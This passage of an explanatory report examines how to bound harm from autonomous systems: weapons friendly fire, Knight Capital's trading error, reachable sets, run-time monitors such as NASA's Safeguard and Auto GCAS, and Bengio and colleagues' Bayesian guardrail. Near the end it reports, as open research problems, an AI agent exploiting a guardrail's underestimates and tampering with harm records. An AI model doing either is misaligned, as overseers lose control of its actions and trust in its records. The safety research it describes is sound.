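On 24 March, a Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The electronic system that should have identified the aircraft as friendly also failed. The battery needed human approval to fire, but its operator accepted the identification and approved the launch. Both of the Tornado's crew died. An internal Army investigation later criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question". The next day, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar.

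The Army put its Patriot batteries on standby to prevent further automatic firing. On 2 April, one battery falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready", either unaware that it was in automatic mode or forgetting that it would then fire by itself. The battery launched a missile that hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why the missile homed in on that aircraft.

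The losses of the Tornado and the F/A-18 were two of only 11 Patriot engagements in the campaign. Scharre thinks a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more friendly aircraft, because nobody could have halted it after the first mistake. He considers the F/A-18 case too unusual to have recurred, but he expects that the misidentification behind the Tornado's loss would have happened again.

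No fully autonomous Patriot fought in Iraq, so nobody can check this directly. The F-16 incident makes it plausible, as do training exercises in which Patriot batteries repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft. But the second shootdown counts against a simple reading of time to correction, because the Army had already intervened after the Tornado when another battery shot down a friendly aircraft nine days later. The Army had put the batteries on standby, which reduced the danger only until an operator changed the setting.

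### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Damage potential also applies to systems other than weapons. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American stockbroker Knight Capital placed millions of unintended stock trades within 45 minutes, costing the firm more than 460 million dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated, and the law firm WilmerHale summarises the findings in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Knight's order-routing program contained discontinued code. While handling 212 small customer orders, the program sent more than 4 million of its own, or about 1,500 a second. It did not detect when the market had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

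Knight's loss averaged about 10 million dollars a minute over 45 minutes. If it had built up steadily, a halt after five minutes would have limited it to about 50 million. That would still have been a serious loss, but the actual loss nearly bankrupted the firm.

Knight's failure had no built-in limit, as a gun has when its magazine empties. The firm had a tool for monitoring its financial risk, but according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary for law students, the tool had no link to the system that sent the orders. Orders therefore did not stop automatically when the firm passed its own capital limits, and they continued while technicians looked for the fault.

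A working limit on Knight's total position would have capped it without anyone having to intervene. By the time the orders stopped, Knight held unwanted positions worth about 6.65 billion dollars. If these had built up steadily, a limit of 100 million dollars would have stopped the program after about 40 seconds, before most people could have worked out what was wrong. When it announced a 12-million-dollar penalty, the SEC (2013) faulted Knight for inadequate safeguards on its market access.

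### When the bound fails

The $50 million figure is only an estimate, because it depends on assumptions about the failure that an analyst could not have checked in advance. Similar assumptions can make a worst-case estimate too low.

People may notice the failure late. Investment Executive reported that Knight's systems sent automated emails about the faulty code before the market opened, but that the firm did not act on them. An analyst who assumed that staff would respond to the first alert would have predicted no loss.

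Even people who know that something is wrong may take a long time to find the cause. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Scharre also describes, the control room had some 2,000 alarms. The operators took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve was stuck open and letting out steam. Some of their actions in the meantime were mistaken. An analyst who had allowed ten minutes for a correction would have underestimated the time by a factor of 14. Supervisors of software agents face a similar difficulty, since an agent's harmful actions may look like its normal work.

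The rate of harm may also change. If Knight's rate of loss had risen steadily from zero, a halt after five minutes would have limited the loss to about 6 million dollars. If half the loss had come in the first five minutes, the same halt would have limited it to 230 million. The average rate over the whole incident is the same in both cases, so a bound has to use the highest rate the system could reach.

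How quickly an autonomous system causes harm can depend on other machines. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. The official report attributed the fall to an automated program that made a large sale in 20 minutes instead of several hours, and to the way high-speed trading programs reacted. Other researchers have disputed this account, but Scharre finds broad agreement that automated trading at least made the fall worse. An analyst could not have predicted the speed of the crash by studying the first program alone. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too quickly, but Scharre notes that no outside authority can do the same in a war.

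Finally, the harm may continue after the system stops. The SEC's order, quoted by Courthouse News, attributes Knight's loss to the positions it was left with. Knight had bought about 3.5 billion dollars' worth of shares in 80 companies and sold about 3.15 billion dollars' worth of shares it did not own in 74 others, so it would lose money if the first group fell in price or the second rose. The loss was about 7 per cent of the combined total. At 3 per cent, the same 45 minutes of trading would have cost about 200 million dollars, and at 12 per cent about 800 million.

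The Three Mile Island accident was a physical example of this problem. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but its core kept producing heat and needed cooling water that was not reaching it. Engineers brought the accident under control and no one died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion.

A more careful version of the formula therefore uses maximum values and adds a term for harm after the stop:

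D ≤ min(r_max × t_max, S) × h_max + L

L is the most harm that could still follow once the system has stopped. For the spraying drone, it might include weedkiller draining into a stream. For a Harpy operator who stops launching, it includes the harm that every weapon still in the air could do.

The stock is often the most dependable term because an engineer can count it, as with the missiles on a drone. The time to correction is much harder to establish because it depends on people, including whether they are paying attention, as well as on the machine.

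### Limits in the American directive

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012, sets rules for autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operators. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator before continuing. Senator Gallego (2026), who wrote to the Pentagon in June about plans to revise the directive, described it as ensuring that weapons are limited to a geographic area and allow for termination.

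These requirements can directly reduce the damage potential. Suppose an autonomous drone carries six missiles and can fire one every ten minutes. A 30-minute limit reduces the number of possible wrong attacks from six to three, even if nobody notices the failure. A two-hour limit would not reduce this number, because the drone would run out of missiles first. An area limit keeps the drone away from targets outside the area, provided its position estimate is correct. If the estimate is wrong, the drone could break the area limit while still obeying the time limit.

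The directive sets no numerical limit on duration or area, so its protection depends on what the commander intends. A commander who authorises a 24-hour search of an entire coast could comply and still accept a very high damage potential. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, explained that the directive did not require a human to approve each attack. The directive also exempted cyber weapons, which are not limited by ammunition or fuel.

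According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision added ethical principles, a flowchart of the approval process and a working group to oversee it, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. It was still the latest version in March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have come out by early December. Gallego worries that a hurried revision could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. In DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warns that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians.

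### Can weapons safety reviews manage the risk?

Some officials think the existing review system can deal with autonomous weapons. In a statement in Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*, the Pentagon says every weapon already needs extensive testing, reviews and management oversight. Autonomous weapons without an exemption also need senior officials' approval before development and again before deployment. Michael Horowitz, the official then responsible for the policy, said before the 2023 update that the directive's basic approach was sound.

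There is a good case for this view, since reviewers can check most of the terms in the formula without a theory of how the drone's software might fail. They can count the missiles, measure how long the drone can fly and test whether it obeys a command to stop. Strict review has also made other dangerous military equipment much safer. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, then introduced a safety programme covering submarine design, materials, construction and testing. In the 40 years that followed, it lost no submarine certified under the programme. Scharre, who gives these figures, doubts that the same approach would work for autonomous weapons.

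Testing is less convincing when a weapon meets very many possible targets. Policymakers might accept a weapon if tests show that it attacks a friendly unit only once in 10,000 encounters. But according to a Pentagon task force, the Patriot batteries in Iraq had millions of potential encounters with friendly aircraft. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 100 mistaken attacks for every million encounters.

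A review also does little good if nobody acts on it. The system that should have identified the Tornado had already performed badly in many training exercises, and the task force could not understand why the military had never properly fixed it.

The Pentagon is trying to speed up some reviews. A September memo on weapons for shooting down drones bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This avoids duplication when the weapon is the same, but with software, someone has to recognise that an update has created a new risk, and that may take new tests.

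Reviewers have the most trouble with the time to correction, because it depends on what people do after the weapon enters service. In October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. Still, if nobody is monitoring a system, a reviewer has no basis for assuming that a human will stop it before it runs out of ammunition or fuel or reaches its time limit.

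## Reachable sets and limits enforced by a separate monitor

Damage potential depends on whether a person notices a failure and stops it in time. Engineers can do without that person by calculating every state the machine could reach in the time available and fitting a simple device that takes over before the machine reaches a harmful one.

### Everything a system could reach

A *reachable set* contains all the states a system could get to within a given time by any action open to it. To define it formally, let x be the state of the system, u the action it takes and d a disturbance such as wind. The state changes at the rate

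ẋ = f(x, u, d)

If the system starts somewhere in a set X₀, its *forward reachable set* at time t is

R(t) = {x(t) : x(0) ∈ X₀, with u(s) ∈ U and d(s) ∈ D for every s from 0 to t}

U contains every action the system can take, and D contains every disturbance the analyst wants to allow for. The reachable set at time t contains every state the system could be in after t seconds, given any possible starting state and any combination of these actions and disturbances. Combining the sets for all times up to t gives the *reachable tube*, which the analyst needs if the system could do harm before time t.

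If a car is moving at 10 metres per second, can brake or accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, and cannot reverse, it can travel at most 10t + 1.5t² metres in t seconds. The least it can travel is 10t − 1.5t² metres until it stops, after 3.3 seconds and 16.7 metres.

| Time | Nearest position | Farthest position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8.5 m | 11.5 m |
| 2 seconds | 14 m | 26 m |
| 5 seconds | 16.7 m | 87.5 m |
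| 10 seconds | 16.7 m | 250 m |

After two seconds, the analyst knows where the car is to within 12 metres, whatever its software has done. After ten seconds, the bound still holds but covers 233 metres of road, which on a town street could include several crossings and a bus stop.

Simulation has the opposite weakness, because it can understate the chance of an extreme outcome. Suppose the analyst simulates the first two seconds many times, letting the car brake or accelerate at random every tenth of a second. About 95 per cent of the runs end between 17 and 23 metres. Only one in a million accelerates the whole time and reaches 26 metres, although a jammed accelerator would take the car that far every time.

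### Over-approximation

An exact reachable set is often too hard to compute, so analysts look for an *over-approximation*, a larger set that is easier to compute and certain to contain the exact one. The circle around the lost delivery drone was an over-approximation because it did not account for the time the drone would need to turn or the buildings in its way.

For the car, an analyst might note only that its speed stays between 4 and 16 metres per second during the first two seconds, so it must cover between 8 and 32 metres in that time. This range is twice as wide as the true one, but it still shows that the car cannot reach a crossing 35 metres ahead. If the crossing is 30 metres ahead, the rough calculation cannot rule out a collision, although the exact one can.

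Over-approximations also tend to include impossible combinations of position and speed. A rectangle covering positions from 14 to 26 metres and speeds from 4 to 16 metres per second contains every state the car can reach after two seconds, but it is three times as large as the true set. One corner represents a car that has travelled 26 metres and is moving at 4 metres per second, but the car could travel that far only by accelerating throughout, so it would be moving at 16 metres per second.

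An over-approximation of the reachable set can cause false alarms, but it includes every dangerous state the system can reach under its assumptions. Analysts accept the false alarms because a set that is too small can leave out a dangerous state.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes the exact set for systems whose motion is too complicated for a formula like the car's. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) describes it as solving a partial differential equation with two competing inputs. One is the system's controls, and the other can be wind or another vehicle.

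Engineers usually work backwards from the harm. Let l(x) be the margin of safety in state x, such as the distance to a wall, so that it is zero or negative once the car has hit the wall. V(x, t) is the smallest margin that will occur between now and a final time T if the controls do the best they can and the disturbances do their worst. It satisfies

min{ l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + maxᵤ min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

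The l(x) − V term prevents V from exceeding the system's current margin. The other term ensures that V never falls when the controls are optimal. If the disturbances are also the worst possible, V stays constant until the system reaches its smallest margin, and it can rise afterwards. All states in which V is zero or less form the *backward reachable tube*, from which no choice of controls is guaranteed to prevent the harm.

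If the car is z metres from a wall and moving towards it at speed v, it needs v²/6 metres to stop, so V = z − v²/6 when T is far enough away. At 10 metres per second, V is 13.3 metres if the wall is 30 metres away, so the car can stop in time. If the wall is 10 metres away, V is −6.7 metres and a collision is unavoidable. While the car brakes as hard as it can, z and v²/6 shrink at the same rate, so V stays constant, as the equation requires.

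An analyst studying a failed car cannot assume that it will brake. She replaces the maximum over u with a minimum, which assumes the worst case for the controls as well. The tube then contains every state from which the car *could* hit the wall. At 10 metres per second with two seconds left, this includes every state in which the wall is within 26 metres.

### The cost of extra variables

A computer normally solves the equation on a grid, storing V for each combination of the state variables' values. With 50 values for each variable, the car's position and speed need 2,500 grid points. Six variables need about 16 billion points, or 62 gigabytes at four bytes each. A flying drone has at least twelve variables, three each for its position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. Its grid would need about a billion terabytes.

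*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) puts the limit for grid methods at about six state variables on standard hardware. Faster computers barely help, since each extra variable multiplies the computation by 50.

Several groups published ways around this limit in 2026. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, trained neural networks to estimate V instead of storing it on a grid. They report accurate results on test problems with up to 80 dimensions, and also used the method to race small self-driving cars whose inputs had more than 16,000 dimensions. *HJ-Gauss* uses random sampling, and *Contract2Reach* (2026) presents another method for problems with many dimensions.

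These methods give up some certainty, however. A grid solution has errors, but engineers can usually reduce them by using a finer grid. A trained network may be accurate almost everywhere and still mark a few dangerous states as safe, so its set of dangerous states is not guaranteed to include all the real ones. The *Unified Overview* also points out that some networks learn from states drawn evenly from the whole state space. For a walking robot, most of those states are physically impossible, for example because one part of the body passes through another.

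*Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) describes a solver that runs in real time on a robot's graphics processor. Fast computation is useful because reachable sets grow so quickly. A car that recalculates its set every tenth of a second can work with the 12-metre range for the next two seconds and never needs the 233-metre range. Frequent recalculation helps a robot avoid danger as it moves, but an analyst deciding in advance whether to allow a journey still has to consider the whole journey.

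### How a monitor makes the set smaller

The reachable set also shrinks if something prevents the system from taking certain actions. A *run-time monitor*, such as a rocket's flight abort system, does this by taking over when the main system nears a preset limit.

Suppose the car must not enter a crossing 60 metres ahead. A monitor measures the distance to the crossing and the car's speed, v, and applies the brakes fully as soon as the distance falls to v²/6. If the main software accelerates as hard as possible, the monitor takes over after 1.7 seconds, when the car has covered 22 metres and is moving at 15 metres per second. The car then stops just short of the crossing. Without the monitor, it could have travelled 250 metres in ten seconds.

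The calculation does not depend on why the software accelerated. Engineers can therefore use software they cannot fully predict, as long as they can check the monitor, which needs only two measurements and one formula. A neural network that drives the car through traffic would be much harder to check.

A real monitor has to act earlier because of delays. If 0.3 seconds pass before the brakes work, the car could gain speed in the meantime, so at 10 metres per second the monitor has to intervene 23 metres before the crossing instead of 16.7. The earlier intervention means the monitor will sometimes stop a car whose software was about to brake anyway.

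### NASA's Safeguard geofence

A *geofence* is a boundary that a drone must stay inside or outside. In *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues break geofencing into four steps: load the limits, navigate within them, identify impending violations and act to avoid them. They cite a fly-away from Fort Huachuca in Arizona as an example of a failure to keep a drone inside its boundary.

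Many drones have geofences in their autopilots, but an autopilot fault can disable the geofence just when it is needed. NASA's Langley Research Center therefore built Safeguard as a separate device. *SAFEGUARD*, by Dill, Young and Hayhurst, describes it as enforcing rules that the operator sets before the flight, such as forbidden zones and limits on speed and height.

Safeguard calculates where the drone would land if its motors stopped now. Geuther, Glaab and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report*, explain how it does this:

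- It starts with a ballistic fall from the drone's present height and speed.
- It adds the effect of a worst-case acceleration lasting 0.55 seconds, in case the drone surges just before the motors stop.
- It adds an allowance for navigation error, a landing buffer chosen by the operator and a small margin for the shape of the boundary.

If the result comes too close to the boundary, Safeguard sends a signal to end the flight. In the NASA tests, this signal fired a small explosive cutter that severed the power wire to the motors. Safeguard also ends the flight if the drone exceeds its height limit, if either of two GPS sources fails, or if the two disagree too much.

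The drone's reachable set shrinks from the full range of its battery to the fenced area. Once its motors stop, the drone can only fall, so a ballistic calculation is enough.

Geuther and colleagues flew Safeguard 48 times, for a total of four hours. In six flights the termination signal only switched on a light, and in two it cut a wire that was not connected to the drone's power. They then armed the system on two drones and let it cut the power.

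One of these tests became a real emergency. A Tarot X6 drone was meant to fly a search pattern and then head for the south-western boundary, but it unexpectedly shot upwards when the operator switched to automatic flight. The autopilot's own safety routine then started an emergency landing without holding position, so the wind carried the drone towards the western boundary. Safeguard cut the power while the safety pilot was still trying to regain control, and the drone came down inside the boundary. This is better evidence than a staged test because nobody had planned the fault.

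The other drone, a DJI S1000, followed its plan and fell into a net that the team had put out for it.

| | Tarot X6 | DJI S1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Height when power was cut | 39.2 m | 28.5 m |
| Horizontal speed | 4.2 m/s | 4.9 m/s |
| Estimated wind | 8 knots | 6 knots |
| Horizontal distance during the fall | about 18 m | about 15 m |
| Distance beyond a simple ballistic estimate | 6.1 m | 3.1 m |

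Both drones travelled further than the distance given by a simple ballistic estimate because of the wind and the lift from propellers that were still spinning. The team had set the landing buffer to zero and relied on the acceleration allowance to cover these effects. That allowance was too small for the Tarot and larger than necessary for the DJI.

Geuther and colleagues therefore recommended a 10-metre buffer for winds of up to 15 knots. In their simulations of those winds, the farthest drone travelled 22.5 metres, 12.4 of which came from the ballistic fall. The new buffer covers almost all of the other 10.1 metres, so any margin has to come from the other allowances. The team had planned more flights to check the new settings.

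The tests show that the method can work, but there were too few to give a good estimate of how often it would fail. Including the two real terminations, the signal worked in ten flights that needed it. A device that failed one time in ten would still have a 35 per cent chance of passing ten such tests.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The F-16 fighter has a monitor with a much longer service record. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have fainted under high acceleration, lost their sense of direction or concentrated too hard on a target. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) attributes about half of all F-16 losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to ground collisions.

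AFRL developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer. The system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground ahead. If a collision is imminent, it takes control at the last moment and pulls the aircraft up.

A simplified example shows what "the last moment" means. An F-16 dives at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, and can pull up with an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared. It follows a circle with a radius of 200²/40 = 1,000 metres and loses 1,000 × (1 − cos 30°) = 134 metres before it levels out. If it first needs a second to roll upright, it loses another 100 metres, so the recovery has to begin at least 234 metres above the ground. In a 60-degree dive, the minimum height is 673 metres.

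The system must not intervene much earlier than this, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, says the system should activate only when it has to. A monitor that interrupted normal flying would give pilots a reason to switch it off.

Before the system entered service, testers at Edwards Air Force Base in California flew it for 141 hours and recorded about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force began using it on F-16s in 2014 and on F-35s in 2019. By July 2020 it had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* now lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported in December that the head of the company's Israeli division called these minimum figures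 when she announced that Israel would install the system. The US Navy will also install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

Auto GCAS does not depend on the pilot being conscious. In a near-accident in Taiwan on 8 December 2025, the pilot of an F-16V without the system fainted during a hard turn, and the aircraft dropped from 20,000 feet to 6,000 (about 6,100 metres to 1,800). He woke up after another pilot had called him repeatedly over the radio, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026).

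AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from this kind of accident. If so, it could prevent about 74 per cent of all F-16 pilot deaths. The list of saves only partly supports the claim because it omits any cases in which the system should have acted but did not. Twelve saves would mean a 98 per cent success rate if there were almost no such failures, but only 50 per cent if there were twelve.

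### What a monitor depends on

A monitor gives a bound only as long as several assumptions hold, and accidents and tests have already shown some of them failing.

The monitor's model of the system's motion has to be right. The car's monitor uses a braking deceleration of 3 metres per second squared. If a wet road halves this, a car that starts braking 16.7 metres before the crossing will enter it at 7 metres per second. NASA's drones also drifted further than their model predicted, but they had enough room for the extra drift.

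The sensors also have to work. Safeguard compares two GPS sources, which detects a fault in one but not a false signal that affects both equally. Geuther and colleagues greatly reduced position errors by moving the GPS antennas from a tray under the drone to its upper deck, where they had a clear view of the sky. In December 2023 an F-16 crashed off South Korea in bad weather after its main and backup navigation systems both failed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024).

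The fault that makes the monitor necessary must not also disable it. In another F-16 crash in South Korea, the aircraft partly lost electrical power 11 seconds after take-off. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that essential systems, including navigation and Auto GCAS, began to fail in less than 30 seconds.

The same question arose after Taiwan lost an F-16V and its pilot in January 2026. The aircraft lacked Auto GCAS, and politicians pressed the air force to install it faster. The air force plans to finish installing it by 2028, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026), and has said that a computer failure might have caused the crash. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, told NOWnews that people should not blame the missing system. Auto GCAS takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer, so it could not have acted if that computer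 had failed. Safeguard avoids this weakness by using its own sensors and bypassing the autopilot, but Auto GCAS has to keep the aircraft flying, so it must use the aircraft's flight controls.

The monitor must also have a safe action available. An F-16 can almost always climb away from the ground. In the NASA tests, Safeguard could enforce the boundary only by dropping the drone, and the DJI was falling at about 17 metres per second by the end of its fall. That is acceptable over empty land but not over a crowd. Cruise's driverless car dragged a pedestrian along the road while carrying out an action that was meant to be safe.

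Ancel (2024) describes more recent NASA tests of a drone system that runs independently of the autopilot, estimates the risk during the flight and carries out a contingency plan, either automatically or through the pilot. The system gives the operator safer options than an immediate fall, but engineers have to check a more complicated monitor.

Finally, someone has to express every important harm as a limit. A drone that stays inside its fence can still hit a person there. Auto GCAS monitors the ground but not other aircraft, and mid-air collisions account for about 24 per cent of F-16 losses. AFRL developed a version that covers both and tested it successfully in 2017, but the Air Force could not field it without a fast, encrypted data link to share aircraft positions. An extra limit may therefore require information that the existing sensors do not provide.

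### When harm is not a place

A computer can calculate the distance to the ground, but a monitor cannot simply measure how far software is from a limit when the risk is an email that might reveal a trade secret. Whether the email does harm depends on who receives it, what they already know and what they do next. An operator can still forbid all emails to outside addresses, but permission limits of this kind also block harmless ones.

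*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a monitor for such cases. Before an AI system acts, a *guardrail* estimates an upper limit on the probability that the action will cause harm. If the limit is above a chosen threshold, the guardrail blocks the action. The operator does not have to describe every harmful state in advance, but needs data that contain information about harm.

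The difficulty is that nobody knows the true probability of harm, because nobody knows exactly how the world works. The guardrail therefore considers many *theories*, each a complete model that gives probabilities for what will be observed and for harm. It weighs each theory τ by how well it explains the data D:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

P(τ) is the theory's *prior*, its probability before any data, and P(τ | D) is its *posterior*, its probability afterwards.

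Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. If the committee votes, the member who is right may be outvoted. If it always adopts the most pessimistic forecast, it will never underestimate the danger, but a single implausible pessimist could stop it from doing anything. Bengio and colleagues propose adopting the most pessimistic forecast among the members who are still plausible.

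Suppose an AI assistant is about to send a customer list to an outside address, and the guardrail's model includes three hypotheses about who owns the address.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The company's accountant | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| A former supplier | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| An impostor | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The weighted average probability of harm is 0.062, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would allow the email if it used the average. If it instead used the most pessimistic plausible theory, its upper bound on the probability of harm would be 0.5, and it would block the email.

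The result depends on which theories count as plausible. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.05, the impostor theory stays in, because 0.1 is more than 0.05 × 1. With α = 0.2, it drops out, the highest probability of harm among the remaining theories is 0.02, and the guardrail lets the email through.

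### What the bound guarantees

Bengio and colleagues prove that, if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, the true theory stays in the plausible set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever it is in the set, the true probability of harm cannot exceed the guardrail's limit.

If the three theories in the example had equal priors of 1/3, choosing α = 0.05 would give a guarantee of about 85 per cent, since δ has to be a little more than 0.05 × 3. With α = 0.2, the guarantee falls to about 40 per cent. Adding equally likely theories weakens the guarantee for a given α. With a million of them, a 95 per cent guarantee requires an α below 0.00000005, so the guardrail would have to take account of some extremely unlikely pessimistic theories.

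This guarantee holds even if the distribution of the data changes over time. Bengio and colleagues also have a simpler result for independent observations from one fixed distribution. Here the guardrail can use the theory with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm. After enough observations, that theory's probability of harm will be at least as high as the true one. The proof does not show how many observations are enough, and Bengio and colleagues consider the assumption of independent data unrealistic.

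Both results require the true theory to be on the list, with a prior above zero, so a missing scenario is still a problem. If none of the theories in the example had included an impostor, the guardrail would have given a wrong answer with high confidence. When the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the posterior settles on the theories that best predict the observations. Such a theory can predict almost all of an assistant's daily work correctly and still be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

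### A test with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a small artificial problem in which an agent repeatedly chose one of ten actions. Each action gave a random reward whose average depended on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, so there were 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible theories. If a reward exceeded a certain value, an explosion ended the round. The actions with the highest average rewards were therefore also the most dangerous. A round lasted at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 rounds for each setting.

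When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected nearly every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward.

This is a modest result for the cautious method. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the mathematical guarantee disappears once α is above about 0.001, and a 95 per cent guarantee needs an α of about 0.00005. At larger values of α, the limit was correct in practice much more often than the guarantee required, but most of the correct cases involved fairly safe actions. When an action's true probability of harm was 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger.

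The experiment also showed how small risks accumulate. Even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its threshold was 0.1, because if each of 25 actions has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm, there is a 93 per cent chance that at least one will. A software agent that takes 10,000 actions, each with a risk of 0.0001, has a 63 per cent chance of causing harm. An operator who wants to limit the risk of a whole task therefore needs to set a much lower threshold for each action or keep a running total of the risk.

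### Open problems and later work

The slot machine example had only 1,024 theories, so a computer could check each one. A full theory of a company's computer network, staff and customers would be far too large to check this way. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the posteriors and to search for cautious theories, and they list the resulting errors as an open problem. An agent might learn to find actions whose risk the neural network underestimates. The guardrail would then fail most often on the actions the agent preferred, much as a geofence fails if it relies on the same wrong position as the autopilot.

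Another open problem is over-caution. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, and the researchers have no upper bound on how much useful work such theories would block. They suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. They also want people to be able to describe harm in ordinary language, with the guardrail accounting for several interpretations, but leave the method to future work.

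The record of past harm can mislead the guardrail too. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories explain the data equally well, so more data will not separate them. If an agent tampers with the records, the data will start to favour the wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues show that, with a small enough α, both theories will very probably still be in the plausible set before any tampering occurs. The guardrail could then block the first attempt if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

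Bengio and other researchers returned to the idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which cites the 2024 bound. They propose a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. It could act as a guardrail for other AI systems, but it would still need a theory accurate enough to recognise a harmful action before anyone had seen its effects.

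## Estimating rare failures from tests and simulation

A guardrail can block only the harms that its theories include, whereas engineers can test a system without a theory of harm. They run the system thousands of times, on the road or in a simulator, and count the failures, so they only have to recognise a failure when it happens. But the worst failures are often too rare to turn up in any test of reasonable length.

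### The rule of three

Suppose a delivery drone completes 10,000 independent test flights without a failure. If p is its true probability of failure per flight, the chance of a clean record over n flights is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

By convention, an analyst rules out any value of p that would make the clean record less than 5 per cent likely. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the highest value she cannot rule out is

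p ≈ 3/n

If a drone completes 10,000 test flights without a failure, the *rule of three* puts the upper limit on its probability of failure per flight at 3 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. The true probability may be much lower, but 10,000 flights are too few to show that. A drone that failed at the upper limit would fail about 300 times in a million deliveries.

Like Kaplan and Garrick's estimate for unlisted scenarios, the limit covers the frequency of failures that nobody imagined, but not their severity. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) repeats an engineers' saying that "tests reveal the presence of problems, but not their absence". The drone would need three million flights without a failure to bring the limit down to one in a million. If it failed once during the test, the 3 in the formula would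 become 4.7.

The flights also have to be independent. If engineers simulate 100 routes 100 times each, with the same weather and the same deterministic software, they have run 100 tests, not 10,000, and the limit is 3 per cent.

An analyst can apply the same rule to the consequences of a failure by counting failures instead of flights. If nobody is hurt in 50 failures, she can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 6 per cent of failures hurt someone. A company whose drones fail twice a week in total would need almost six months to record 50 failures, and a company with fewer failures would need longer.

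### How far a driverless car has to drive

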